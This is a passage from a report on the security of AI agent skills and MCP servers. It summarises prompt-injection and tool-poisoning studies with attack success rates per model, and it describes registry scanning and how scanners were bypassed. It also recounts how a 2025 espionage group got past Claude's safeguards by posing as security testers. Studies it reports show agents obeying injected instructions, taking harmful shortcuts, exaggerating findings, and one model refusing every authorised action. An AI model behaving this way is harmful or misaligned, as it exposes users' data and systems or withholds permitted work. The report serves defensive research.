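| Understated | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated | 147 | 19% |
| Understated in one respect, overstated in another | 157 | 20% |
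| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Lists that understate what a skill can do are more common, but they mainly mislead people who read them. Overstating has a more direct effect, because the user is no longer prompted about a tool that the skill doesn't need. This happened in 304 listings. Publishers on ClawHub filled in the field more often than those on skillsmp.com (17.7 percent against 9.9 percent), but 88 percent of their lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp.com.

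Pandey and colleagues learned less from running the listed skills than from reading them. They recorded shell commands in 518 runs, about one in twelve, although half of the listings could use a shell. The true share is probably higher, because a single session covers few of a skill's functions. But in a smaller group with control runs, the controls also showed shell use for every listing, so some of the 518 may reflect the agent's ordinary behavior rather than the skill.

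Reading and running also flagged mostly different listings as malicious. Reading flagged 303, running flagged 44, and only 11 were on both lists. These counts don't show which method was right, because people had not finished checking the flags and the scanner gave a different verdict in 16 percent of 89 repeat scans. Liu, Chen and colleagues got much clearer results from their runs, probably in large part because two people examined every suspicious run.

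## Experiments on agents that load shared components

Running a skill in a sandbox shows what it does with one agent. Another agent might refuse the same instructions, so researchers also give the same altered component to many models and compare how they respond. Separate experiments measure how much harmless skills improve an agent's work. Those results also matter for model review, because skills can give a model new abilities after its release.

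### How the injection experiments work

The experimenter gives an agent an ordinary task, such as editing a presentation, and installs a skill that helps with it. The skill is genuine except for one added instruction that serves an attacker. The experimenter then measures the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the added instruction, and task completion, which is the share in which it finishes the user's task.

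An attack success rate means little without the agent's task completion rate, since an agent that ignored every skill would score perfectly on security but be useless. Attacks are also harder to notice when the agent still completes the user's task, as the postmark-mcp case showed.

### Skill-Inject

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026) presents 202 test pairs built on 23 skills, each combining a task with an injected instruction. In 76 pairs the instruction is obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files or locking them for ransom. The other 126 are contextual, meaning that whether the instruction is harmful depends on the circumstances. Copying a document to an outside server, for instance, may be a company's normal backup routine or it may be theft.

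To remove that ambiguity, the researchers ran the contextual pairs under three conditions. In one, the agent had no policy. In another, its standing instructions forbade the action, and in the third they authorised it, so obeying the skill was correct. Each model ran in its own company's harness (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI).

The table gives attack success rates for the obviously harmful instructions. The right-hand column shows the share of instructions that worked at least once in five tries with different skills, tasks and positions in the file. Its results cover fewer instructions than those in the middle column and come from different judges, so small differences between the columns mean little.

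| Model | One try | At least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

Contextual instructions worked more often. With no policy, their success rate ranged from 41 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" appears to come from this condition. Obeying is hardest to call a mistake here, and Schmotz and colleagues warn against penalising it too heavily. The rates for obvious instructions are lower but still serious, and they are better evidence of a security failure.

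A policy that forbade the action helped, but not enough. Averaged over three models, it cut the rate from 46.8 to 26.1 percent.

Instructions also worked more often when the harmful part sat in a script than when it stood in SKILL.md, by 71.8 to 53.8 percent for contextual instructions and 62.8 to 53.7 percent for obvious ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it. (The paper's text puts the average increase at over 30 points, which its own table contradicts.)

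### Reruns with later models and better attacks

These tests used ordinary attacks on models from early 2026. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a more refined method, POISE, that succeeded 89 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 in Codex. That test used only 25 of the Skill-Inject tasks, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 18.3 percent above. Still, the large gap suggests that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

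In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran Skill-Inject on 13 models. They describe Skill-Inject's four groups of results as levels of difficulty, but three of the groups are the policy conditions. Their overall rate for each model therefore counts permitted actions as failures. Each group's separate rate is more useful. The table shows how often eight of the models carried out the added instruction.

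| Model | Obviously harmful | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.4% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| GLM-5 | 36.6% | 39.6% | 11.5% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.2% | 59.0% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
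| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 82.7% | 40.3% | 82.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.1% | 60.4% | 36.7% | 66.9% |

Higher figures are better in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 did none of the authorised actions, so its near-perfect security came partly from refusing whatever looked suspicious. If a company had wanted a skill to back up its documents, the skill would have failed. The policy affected DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour far more, with a gap of 45 points between authorised and forbidden actions, but the model also followed most of the obviously harmful instructions.

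The rerun is weak evidence of progress over time because no model appears in both studies and Hu and colleagues apparently did not use the companies' own harnesses. On obvious instructions, the figure for Anthropic's largest model fell from 15.9 percent (Opus 4.5) to 6.1 percent (Opus 4.6), while the figure for OpenAI's general model rose slightly, from 18.3 percent (GPT-5.2) to 20.7 percent (GPT-5.4).

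An agent that resists bad skills can still behave unsafely. In Hu and colleagues' test of 716 programming tasks, Opus 4.6 did something harmful in 43.7 percent of runs when a project's files contained malicious instructions, and in 60.2 percent when there was no attacker but a risky shortcut was available. These percentages are higher because they exclude runs in which the agent failed or refused without good reason. Across all models, only about a quarter of the harmful runs came from following an injected instruction, while nearly half came from misunderstanding the task.

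### A test with every action approved in advance

Yang, Fu and colleagues (August 2026) reported much higher success rates in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They tested Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, on 2,826 skills that presented a harmful command as routine work. Gemini CLI went along with the command in about 96 percent of runs and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 percent. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2 percent of runs. Qwen Code's compliance rate fell to 38.5 percent when the command would send data out, while Gemini CLI's was 95.5 percent.

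Several design choices push these rates up. Both agents ran with every action approved in advance, the user's request told them to carry out the necessary steps without asking, and a run counted as a success if the agent merely announced that it would run the command. Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3 Flash, which had obeyed 62.2 percent of obvious instructions in Skill-Inject in the same harness. A cleverer attacker could do better, which is why Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but an agent that has to ask its user for permission or runs in a stricter harness might do less harm than they measured.

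### Altered tool descriptions in MCP servers

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, built 32 cases of tool poisoning in MCP servers and ran each one five times on eight models. They looked for evidence in the sandbox, such as a new file or a server log entry, rather than relying on the agent's report.

The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3 percent for Qwen3 32B to 99.7 percent for GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's task at least 90 percent of the time, so most victims would not have noticed the attack. On average across the eight models, instructions to contact an outside party without permission worked 96 percent of the time, and instructions to misuse files worked 77 percent of the time.

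Altering the description of an existing tool worked better than adding a new malicious tool (95.2 against 82.8 percent). Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' trust in familiar tools. But the two groups of cases also presented the harmful step differently, which could explain some of the gap. If familiarity is the cause, takeovers and later alterations are a particular risk for deployers, because they affect components already in use.

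Two of the paper's broader conclusions are less well supported. It reports that a filter meant to block attacks made Gemini 2.5 Pro more vulnerable, but the increase, from 98.0 to 99.8 percent, amounts to about three runs out of 160. It also argues that the most capable models are the most vulnerable because they follow instructions diligently, but its main example, GPT-4o, was one of the oldest models tested. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since trained newer ones specifically to resist injections.

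### What developers report about current models

That training seems to have worked well on the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of prompt injections in third-party material, compared with 96.23 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell roughly eighteenfold. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so the model may do worse against attacks less like those in its training.

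Anthropic reports similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

A model's resistance to injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding setting, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th attempt. A single injection score is therefore of little use to a deployer unless their setting is close to the one tested.

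The system-card results also apply only partly to skills, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in emails and web pages but is supposed to follow those in a skill. The same VentureBeat article describes a test of Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with folders on a user's computer. The security company PromptArmor put a file disguised as a skill in such a folder and got the agent to send out private data, first with Claude Haiku and then with Opus 4.5. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may well do much better on malicious skills, but the newest models in Hu and colleagues' rerun were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

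### From exposure to harm

All these experiments begin with the altered component already installed, so they measure how likely harm is after exposure but not how often people are exposed. Their results are therefore not the probability of a breach in real use, a caution that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also gives about OpenAI's figures.

The share of users harmed can be much lower than the rate at which agents obey malicious skills. As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 people each install one skill at random from collections in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 skills is malicious, as in the studies described earlier. Between 10 and 50 people would get a malicious skill. If their agents obeyed it 20 percent of the time, 2 to 10 people would be harmed, or at most 0.1 percent of those who installed a skill.

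Real users could fare better than these experiments suggest, because they don't choose skills at random and a skill does nothing until a task calls for it. They could also fare worse, because an installed malicious skill can do harm each time the agent uses it. The ClawHub campaign of early 2026 also worked largely by persuading people to install a program themselves, and an agent that refuses harmful instructions offers little protection against that.

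### How much skills add to an agent's abilities

Harmless skills can change what an agent can do by a surprising amount. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without suitable skills. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. An automatic test marked each result, and skills could not contain the answer to a particular task.

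The average success rate rose from 33.9 percent without skills to 50.5 percent with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in the natural sciences (28.8 points) and less in software engineering (11.6 points), where models already know the usual procedures. Skills sometimes made up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9 percent of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them.

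Agents also did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. Long, exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points on average, while compact ones added 19.

The 16.6-point average probably overstates what a typical user gains. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the remaining tasks favour skills. People had also picked the right skills for each task in advance. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that this makes the result an upper bound, because an ordinary agent must find the relevant skill among many that don't apply, and may load the wrong one. They plan to compare hand-picked skills with a library the agent has to search, on models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment had only four tasks and no results when they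 described it in November 2026.

The gain may also shrink as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic warning that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and suggesting that some be removed. The benchmark evidence for a general decline is mixed. In the same harness, skills added 8.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11.1 for the older Opus 4.7, but 15.8 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test.

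Agents did 8 to 12 points worse when they wrote their own skills before starting than when they had no skills. Some of that loss came from agents never opening the skills they had written, or from spending effort on writing them instead of on the task. The result still suggests that good skills contained human know-how that these models could not easily supply themselves.

### The same model in different harnesses

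A skill also needs a harness that uses it well. Li and colleagues tested three models, each in its developer's harness and in OpenHands, an open-source one.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
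| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. The choice of harness made a difference of about one point without skills and of eight points with the same skills installed. A comparison without skills would have wrongly suggested that the two harnesses were interchangeable. All three models gained more from skills in their own company's harness, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

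Harnesses can matter even more on other kinds of task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent with one harness and 99 percent with a new adapter, so the lower score greatly understated the model's ability.

Harmful behaviour seems to depend less on the harness, at least among simple ones. When Hu and colleagues repeated 100 of their tasks in three harnesses, the average rate of harmful runs stayed between 68 and 71 percent. The share of runs in which agents failed or needlessly refused roughly doubled in two of the harnesses. None of the three was a commercial product with its own permission system, where one would expect larger safety differences.

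### What a model review can miss

If a model fails at a dangerous task without help, a developer reviewing it may conclude that it is too weak to do the task. Good skills, servers or harnesses that appear after the model's release could make that conclusion wrong.

How serious this is depends on how thoroughly the developer tested the model. Careful testers give a model strong tools and expert instructions to find out what it could do for a skilled user, and these may already provide most of what a public skill would add. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity based on what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so its assessment does not assume a model without tools. The SkillsBench gains are also poor evidence about dangerous abilities. Skills added 18.9 points in cybersecurity, but that figure comes from only seven tasks, and the two that Li and colleagues single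 out appear to involve detecting attacks.

Developers disclose little about tests with third-party components. OpenAI reports how safely Astra acts in chats with plugins connected, but that evaluation covers sensitive or unsafe situations in general and does not test malicious plugins. VentureBeat found that the big four American developers' disclosures about prompt injection differ too much to compare quickly. Meta, for example, reports that its separate protective software cut attack success from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on a public benchmark, but those figures describe the software, not a model in a deployed product.

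The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no published third-party testing for 23. These counts cover all safety testing, so published tests of these agents with components made by outsiders must be at least as rare.

Developers can also monitor a model after its release. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. This can in principle cover skills that did not exist when the model came out. But it works only while the model runs on servers where the developer can see what it does. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they connect to it or take it back.

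### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a real case in which people extended a released model for harm. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

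The attackers mostly connected ordinary open-source security tools to Claude through MCP servers. They got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing legitimate tests. In this case, the agent's user was the attacker rather than the victim. The components worked as intended, and a registry screening for malicious code would have had no reason to reject them, because honest security testers use the same tools every day.

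The report does not measure how much the tools added, since nobody ran the same campaign without them. The agent sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, which it could do because the attackers were using a model on Anthropic's servers.

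## How registries review components, and how that review has performed

Skill registries did little checking when attackers filled ClawHub with password stealers in January 2026. By March, ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory were all scanning their listings, and ClawHub and Skills.sh have since added more scanners. The official catalogue of MCP servers still leaves scanning to others.

| Registry | Described as of | Publisher's identity | Where the files are | Who checks them |
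|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | March to November 2026 | GitHub login | On ClawHub | ClawHub, with three outside scanners |
| Skills.sh | February to June 2026 | No check | Mostly on GitHub | Outside companies |
| SkillsDirectory | March 2026 | GitHub login | On GitHub | SkillsDirectory, with fixed rules |
| MCP Registry | September 2025 to July 2026 | GitHub account or web domain | On npm, PyPI and elsewhere | Other registries |
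| NVIDIA's skills catalogue | 2026 | NVIDIA's own skills | Copied daily from NVIDIA's repositories | NVIDIA |

### ClawHub since February 2026

After the reports of February 2026, OpenClaw began to check every upload to ClawHub with VirusTotal. According to TechInformed, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill and compares it with those of files already in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, it sends the whole skill for analysis, and a language model assesses what the code does. OpenClaw told publishers that ClawHub would scan skills after publication, automatically approve those judged benign, and immediately block downloads of those judged malicious. ClawHub was also to rescan all active skills every day. ClawHub's own review tool, ClawScan, became the other main check.

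Both checks were running when Unit 42 found the five malicious skills described earlier. According to Unit 42, in mid-May ClawHub's audit passed one of the two fake TradingView assistants and had no verdict on the other. Both assistants used the January campaign's method, so the audit failed to recognise a known trick. The audit page for omnicogg also showed an overall pass, although JFrog had already reported the skill.

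The miss rate can't be calculated from the five missed skills, because Unit 42 did not count how many malicious uploads the checks had stopped. Koc and colleagues found that ClawHub's automated review had classed 206 skills as malicious by the end of May, so the checks were stopping some malicious uploads.

On 1 June OpenClaw announced two additions made with the chip company NVIDIA. SkillSpector is the scanner that flagged nearly half of ClawHub in Koc and colleagues' comparison, and the Skill Card is a summary that comes with every published skill. OpenClaw says that the card lists who published the skill, what it can do, where it came from and what ClawScan found, and that ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying the publisher's description. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes both additions as checks before publication, which would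 be earlier in the process than the VirusTotal scan announced in February.

By September ClawHub had added a third outside scanner, A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that ClawScan weighs the scanners' findings and mainly checks whether a skill's name, declared permissions and contents are consistent. Users see two ratings. The risk level describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended, and the audit status indicates how cautious to be. A skill that publishes articles from the user's account might have a medium risk level and the status "Review" without being malicious.

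A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python files, so in September ClawHub was rejecting every skill that contained one. That was safer than accepting content that a scanner can't read, which is probably how omnicogg got past the checks in spring. Some honest publishers will have had to repackage their skills.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how removal worked in late November. Any signed-in user could report a listing, and staff could hide it, hold it for review or ban its publisher. ClawHub also checked publishers daily for signs of abuse. Publishers who crossed a set threshold got an automatic warning and could automatically lose their accounts if nothing had changed by the deadline. Owners of banned accounts could appeal through a form. According to OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, the rules in June already banned disguised installation commands, inflated download counts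 and mass uploads of near-identical skills, all of which had appeared on the registry.

Publishers whose skill ClawHub blocks can download the scan results, correct the skill and submit it again. This is fair to publishers whose skills were blocked by mistake, but it also gives attackers feedback. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's malware detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners then connected to Skills.sh. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep revising the package until it passes.

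### Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory

Skills.sh has no publishing step. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* (February 2026) calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry". Anyone can put a skill in a public GitHub repository, and it appears on Skills.sh once somebody installs it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting on. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the site did not authenticate publishers.

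That first installation also triggers the review. Audits appear within minutes, according to a June 2026 version of skills.sh's *API Reference*. The first person to install a skill therefore does so before anyone has checked it. Only a few people are likely to install a new skill in those minutes, so this gap matters less than what happens to skills that fail the audits.

In February, Vercel used Anthropic's model Claude to review the text files in a skill's folder. It instructed Claude to judge whether a user who read the skill could understand what it would do, and to flag code that nobody could reasonably read. Claude was not asked to object to every skill that fetches data or reads passwords, since many need to. The only evidence Vercel published that the review worked was that it caught one malicious skill, which Vercel had written itself.

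Outside companies now audit the skills on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* named Gen, Socket and Snyk, and Runlayer and ZeroLeaks had joined them by June. Users can read each company's verdict on the skill's page, and newer versions of the command-line tool also show it before installation. A skill flagged as malicious disappears from rankings and search results, but its page stays up with a warning.

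Complete exclusion is much rarer. As of May, skills.sh excluded a skill only if it failed every partner's audit. Scanners rarely agree, so this rule will seldom exclude a skill, but it protects honest publishers from one scanner's mistakes.

Vercel also has to protect the rankings, because people tried to inflate installation counts within days of the site's launch. An AI agent now looks for suspicious patterns, such as installations that arrive evenly around the clock, and a person confirms each finding before Vercel adjusts the counts. Anyone who thinks a skill is malicious can report it through Vercel's security disclosure process.

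SkillsDirectory falls between the other two. In March 2026 it required a GitHub login, moderated submissions and applied more than 50 fixed detection rules. Those rules marked 6 percent of its skills as suspicious. The files stayed on GitHub. Users could download a skill from the SkillsDirectory website, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that the registry's command-line tool fetched the skill from GitHub instead.

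### The official MCP Registry

The MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and the Model Context Protocol project still called it a preview in July 2026. It stores a short record for each server, with a name, a version and either the package to install or the address to connect to. The code stays on npm, PyPI or the operator's own computers. StackOne, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, counted just over 23,700 servers in the registry on 20 August 2026.

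The Model Context Protocol registry has the most developed identity check of the four public registries. A publisher who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can register only names that begin with io.github.alice, and a publisher who wants a name based on a company's web domain must prove control of that domain. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* adds that an npm package must contain the server's registered name, which prevents people from listing someone else's package as their own.

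The registry does not scan code. It leaves that to the package registries that store the code and to the marketplaces that copy its records, such as GitHub's MCP registry. Augment Code says GitHub's registry offers one-click installation in Microsoft's programming tools. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* warns that users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they keep servers with known security flaws. Their definition of illegal content includes "hacking tools", which they do not define and which could include programs that security testers use legitimately.

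When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its record "deleted", but the record normally stays available to marketplaces, which can drop the server or keep it. Keeping the record available suits a registry that mainly supplies other catalogues, because they need to learn about removals. However, a removal protects a marketplace's users only if that marketplace acts on it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers cannot withdraw their own servers and can only add new versions.

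### Catalogues run by model developers

NVIDIA, which develops AI models as well as chips, has a much narrower catalogue. It lists only skills that NVIDIA has verified, which teach agents to use NVIDIA's own software. Product teams maintain the skills in their own repositories, and an automated process copies them to the catalogue every day. To add a skill, an impostor would have to break into one of those repositories, as an attacker did with Postman's packages. This makes the catalogue safer, but users find almost nothing there from anyone but NVIDIA.

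Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, can install plugins from marketplaces that other people run. Red Hat (2026), a company that sells open-source software to businesses, warned in August that these plugins had all the user's permissions and no sandbox. It also found no version lock and no check of the files on update, so reinstalling a plugin would fetch whatever its repository contained at that moment. Some marketplaces lock their plugins to a reviewed version, so Red Hat's finding about version locks probably applies to those that don't.

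### What can change after a review

A review covers one version of a skill at one moment. The agent may later receive different content through an update, an altered repository or material the skill fetches from elsewhere.

ClawHub's daily rescan can catch an old file that antivirus companies have only now recognised as malware. It would not have revealed a change in the product list that money-radar fetched from its publisher's website, because the list was not in the skill. The MCP Registry does not let publishers alter a version's record once it is public, but for a remote server this keeps only the server's address from changing, and the program running there can still change.

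Vercel wrote in February that it reviewed a skill again whenever its files changed. But the copied Paperclip skills stayed on Skills.sh for three weeks in July after their setup guide had become malicious. Either Vercel did not review the skills again, or it approved the new files, or the guide was outside the folder it reviewed, as was the case for the skills that reached the guide through another skill.

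Security companies have also tested these limits. In June 2026 AIR Security, which was launching its own marketplace, reported that a harmless test skill had passed every scanner it tried and reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and The Hacker News reported no response from the scanners' makers. In September the same company disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents enforced version locks on plugins. When Constantin (2026) described the flaw in *Plugin4Shell*, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it, Microsoft had not, and Google said it would retire its agent instead.

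### Abandoned repositories

Indexing registries have an additional weakness because they link to files stored somewhere they don't control. If a developer renames a GitHub account, the old name may become available, and a stranger who claims it could then supply the files for every listing that still points there. The registry's link and installation count would look the same as before.

Of the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found exposed in this way, 77 were on Skills.sh (about 1 in 1,000 of its listings) and pointed to five repositories. The other 44 were on SkillsDirectory (about 1 in 750) and pointed to two. The exposed skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but the most popular had 2,032. The researchers reserved the vacant account names so that attackers could not take them, and reported no takeovers.

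The true number was probably higher, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. Links also break for ordinary reasons. Besides the missing files described earlier, 3,991 repositories no longer contained the skills that Skills.sh listed, and 188 had become private or required a login.

ClawHub avoids this problem by distributing the files itself. But hosting gives little protection against a publisher who intends harm from the start, as the campaign of early 2026 showed.

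### What each remedy stops

Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that both indexing registries distribute stored copies, as ClawHub does. A stored snapshot ensures that users get the files the registry reviewed, even if the repository later changes. It would have stopped the Paperclip attacker from altering listed skills just by editing files on GitHub, because the new version would first have had to go through the registry. Skills.sh seems to have partly adopted this practice. In June it kept copies and fingerprints of many skills, but its installation links still led to the original source. Snapshots don't protect users from a first version that is already malicious or from material the skill fetches from elsewhere.

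A version lock, set by the user, makes the harness install only one particular version. It is reliable only if the harness checks the files it receives, which is why Plugin4Shell mattered. Locking the software that Postman's build downloaded would probably have kept the infected packages out. But locks also delay fixes. Anyone who had locked mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 would have kept its serious flaw after the maintainer fixed it. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, which delivers fixes and malicious changes equally fast. Users cannot lock a remote server.

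Publisher authentication makes impersonation harder. Under the MCP Registry's rules, the man who uploaded postmark-mcp could not have used a name based on Postmark's web domain. He could still have registered it under his own GitHub account, and many users would not have noticed the difference. Singh points out in *The State of MCP Registries* that look-alike names remain possible in the registry. Authentication also does not help when an attacker has stolen a genuine publisher's keys, as in the Postman incident.

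GitHub already retires the names of some popular repositories so that nobody can reuse them after the owner moves. The seven abandoned repositories were exposed because they had not reached the required number of downloads. Lowering the threshold would protect most repositories like these, with only a small inconvenience to newcomers who want the same names. It would not protect repositories whose owners are still active but have lost control of their accounts.

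Declared permissions let a reviewer compare what a publisher says a skill needs with what the skill contains, and ClawHub treats undeclared passwords or access as grounds for a report. But most of the declared tool lists that Pandey and colleagues checked did not match the contents of the skill's folder. Verified Skill Cards may be more accurate because ClawHub does not rely on the publisher for them. Both protect only people who read them, unless the harness also blocks whatever was not declared. Even then, a skill like money-radar could still get internet access, because its publisher could truthfully declare that it needs it.

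Isolation is the only one of these measures that still helps when a malicious component has passed review and the agent follows its instructions. *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes a free NVIDIA package that isolates OpenClaw agents using policy-based limits, though it was still an early preview in 2026. Isolation protects least when a skill legitimately needs the access an attacker wants. An email skill must be able to read and send mail, so a container that allows this also allows a malicious version to forward private messages. Isolation also does not prevent bad advice.

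Once someone recognises a component as malicious, removing it quickly limits how many more people install it, but does not delete the copies already installed. For the Paperclip copies, earlier detection would have helped far more than faster removal, because Vercel and GitHub acted within hours of hearing about them. The omnicogg skill, by contrast, stayed up for two months after JFrog reported it.

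For Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, stored snapshots look like the best first step, because the registries would no longer depend on abandoned repositories and users would not have to do anything. ClawHub has less to gain from further work on distribution. Its known failures were malicious skills that its reviewers passed, so better review and stronger isolation matter more there.

### The cost of a better review

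Registries could improve review by having a language model read the project around each skill, for about one cent each. Holzbauer and colleagues estimate that the cost would fall to $0.0021 if the model's provider charged less for text it had already processed. At that lower rate, checking all 86,800 skills that Skills.sh listed in March would cost about $180.

The spending would mostly reduce false alarms, which would leave human reviewers more time for the skills that remain suspicious. To use the method, ClawHub could ask publishers to link to the wider project a skill belongs to. It already advises them to link to their source where possible.

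### What outsiders could check

Much of what is known about these reviews comes from people who could examine them without the registries' permission. Holzbauer and colleagues could compare scanners because ClawHub and Skills.sh publish their verdicts. While building their ClawHub crawler from the registry's public source code, they found that ClawHub was exposing the email addresses behind publishers' GitHub accounts, which neither site normally shows. This leak harms publishers who wanted to stay anonymous, and ClawHub's staff had apparently overlooked it.

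Outside audits also led to the removal of skills, such as those reported by Unit 42 and by Liu, Chen and colleagues. According to codepipelines.pages.dev's *OpenClaw Adds NVIDIA Skill Security* (2026), OpenClaw released a public set of scan results in June, so others can test its verdicts without repeating every scan.

This kind of checking is hardest for remote MCP servers, because outsiders can search the MCP Registry's records for suspicious names but cannot see the servers' code.

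## Who governs the shared formats and protocols

The maintainers of the skills format could add the permissions field it lacks, which gives them some influence over how well others can check skills. The skills format and MCP are now projects of the Agentic AI Foundation, whose founders call it neutral ground. Three researchers at the University of Michigan argue that its openness gives users little real power.

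### Licence, specification and governance

Model Context Protocol's governance rules put the project's code and specification under Apache 2.0, an open licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work. A company that releases its work this way can no longer stop a competitor from using it or publishing a modified fork.

An open specification is a public description detailed enough for others to build compatible products. Its owner gives up control over who builds them but can rewrite the specification, and everyone else must then follow or lose compatibility.

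Open governance gives outsiders a say in the next version of a format or protocol. How much control the owner gives up depends on who holds the votes and vetoes.

Anthropic continued to govern the skills format for ten months after opening the specification, then donated the format to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. In the foundation's announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), David Soria Parra of Anthropic said the donation would ensure that anyone building with skills "can shape what's next", which implies that they had less say before.

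The right to fork MCP gives people much less influence over the protocol than a vote on its design would. Anyone could publish a rival version, but it would be of little use until the makers of popular agents and the operators of thousands of servers adopted it.

### The foundation and its members

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, announced the new foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP. The payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent framework, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for telling coding agents how to work on a particular project.

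The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named 49 members at its launch. By October 2026 it had ten projects and 305 members, including Vercel, which runs Skills.sh (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The projects include the original three, the skills format, A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) and OpenSandbox (Alibaba's software for running agents' code in isolation).

Members' rights depend on their tier. The table shows the Agentic AI Foundation's listed dues for organisations already in the Linux Foundation. Other organisations pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

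| Tier | Dues | Place on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None listed |
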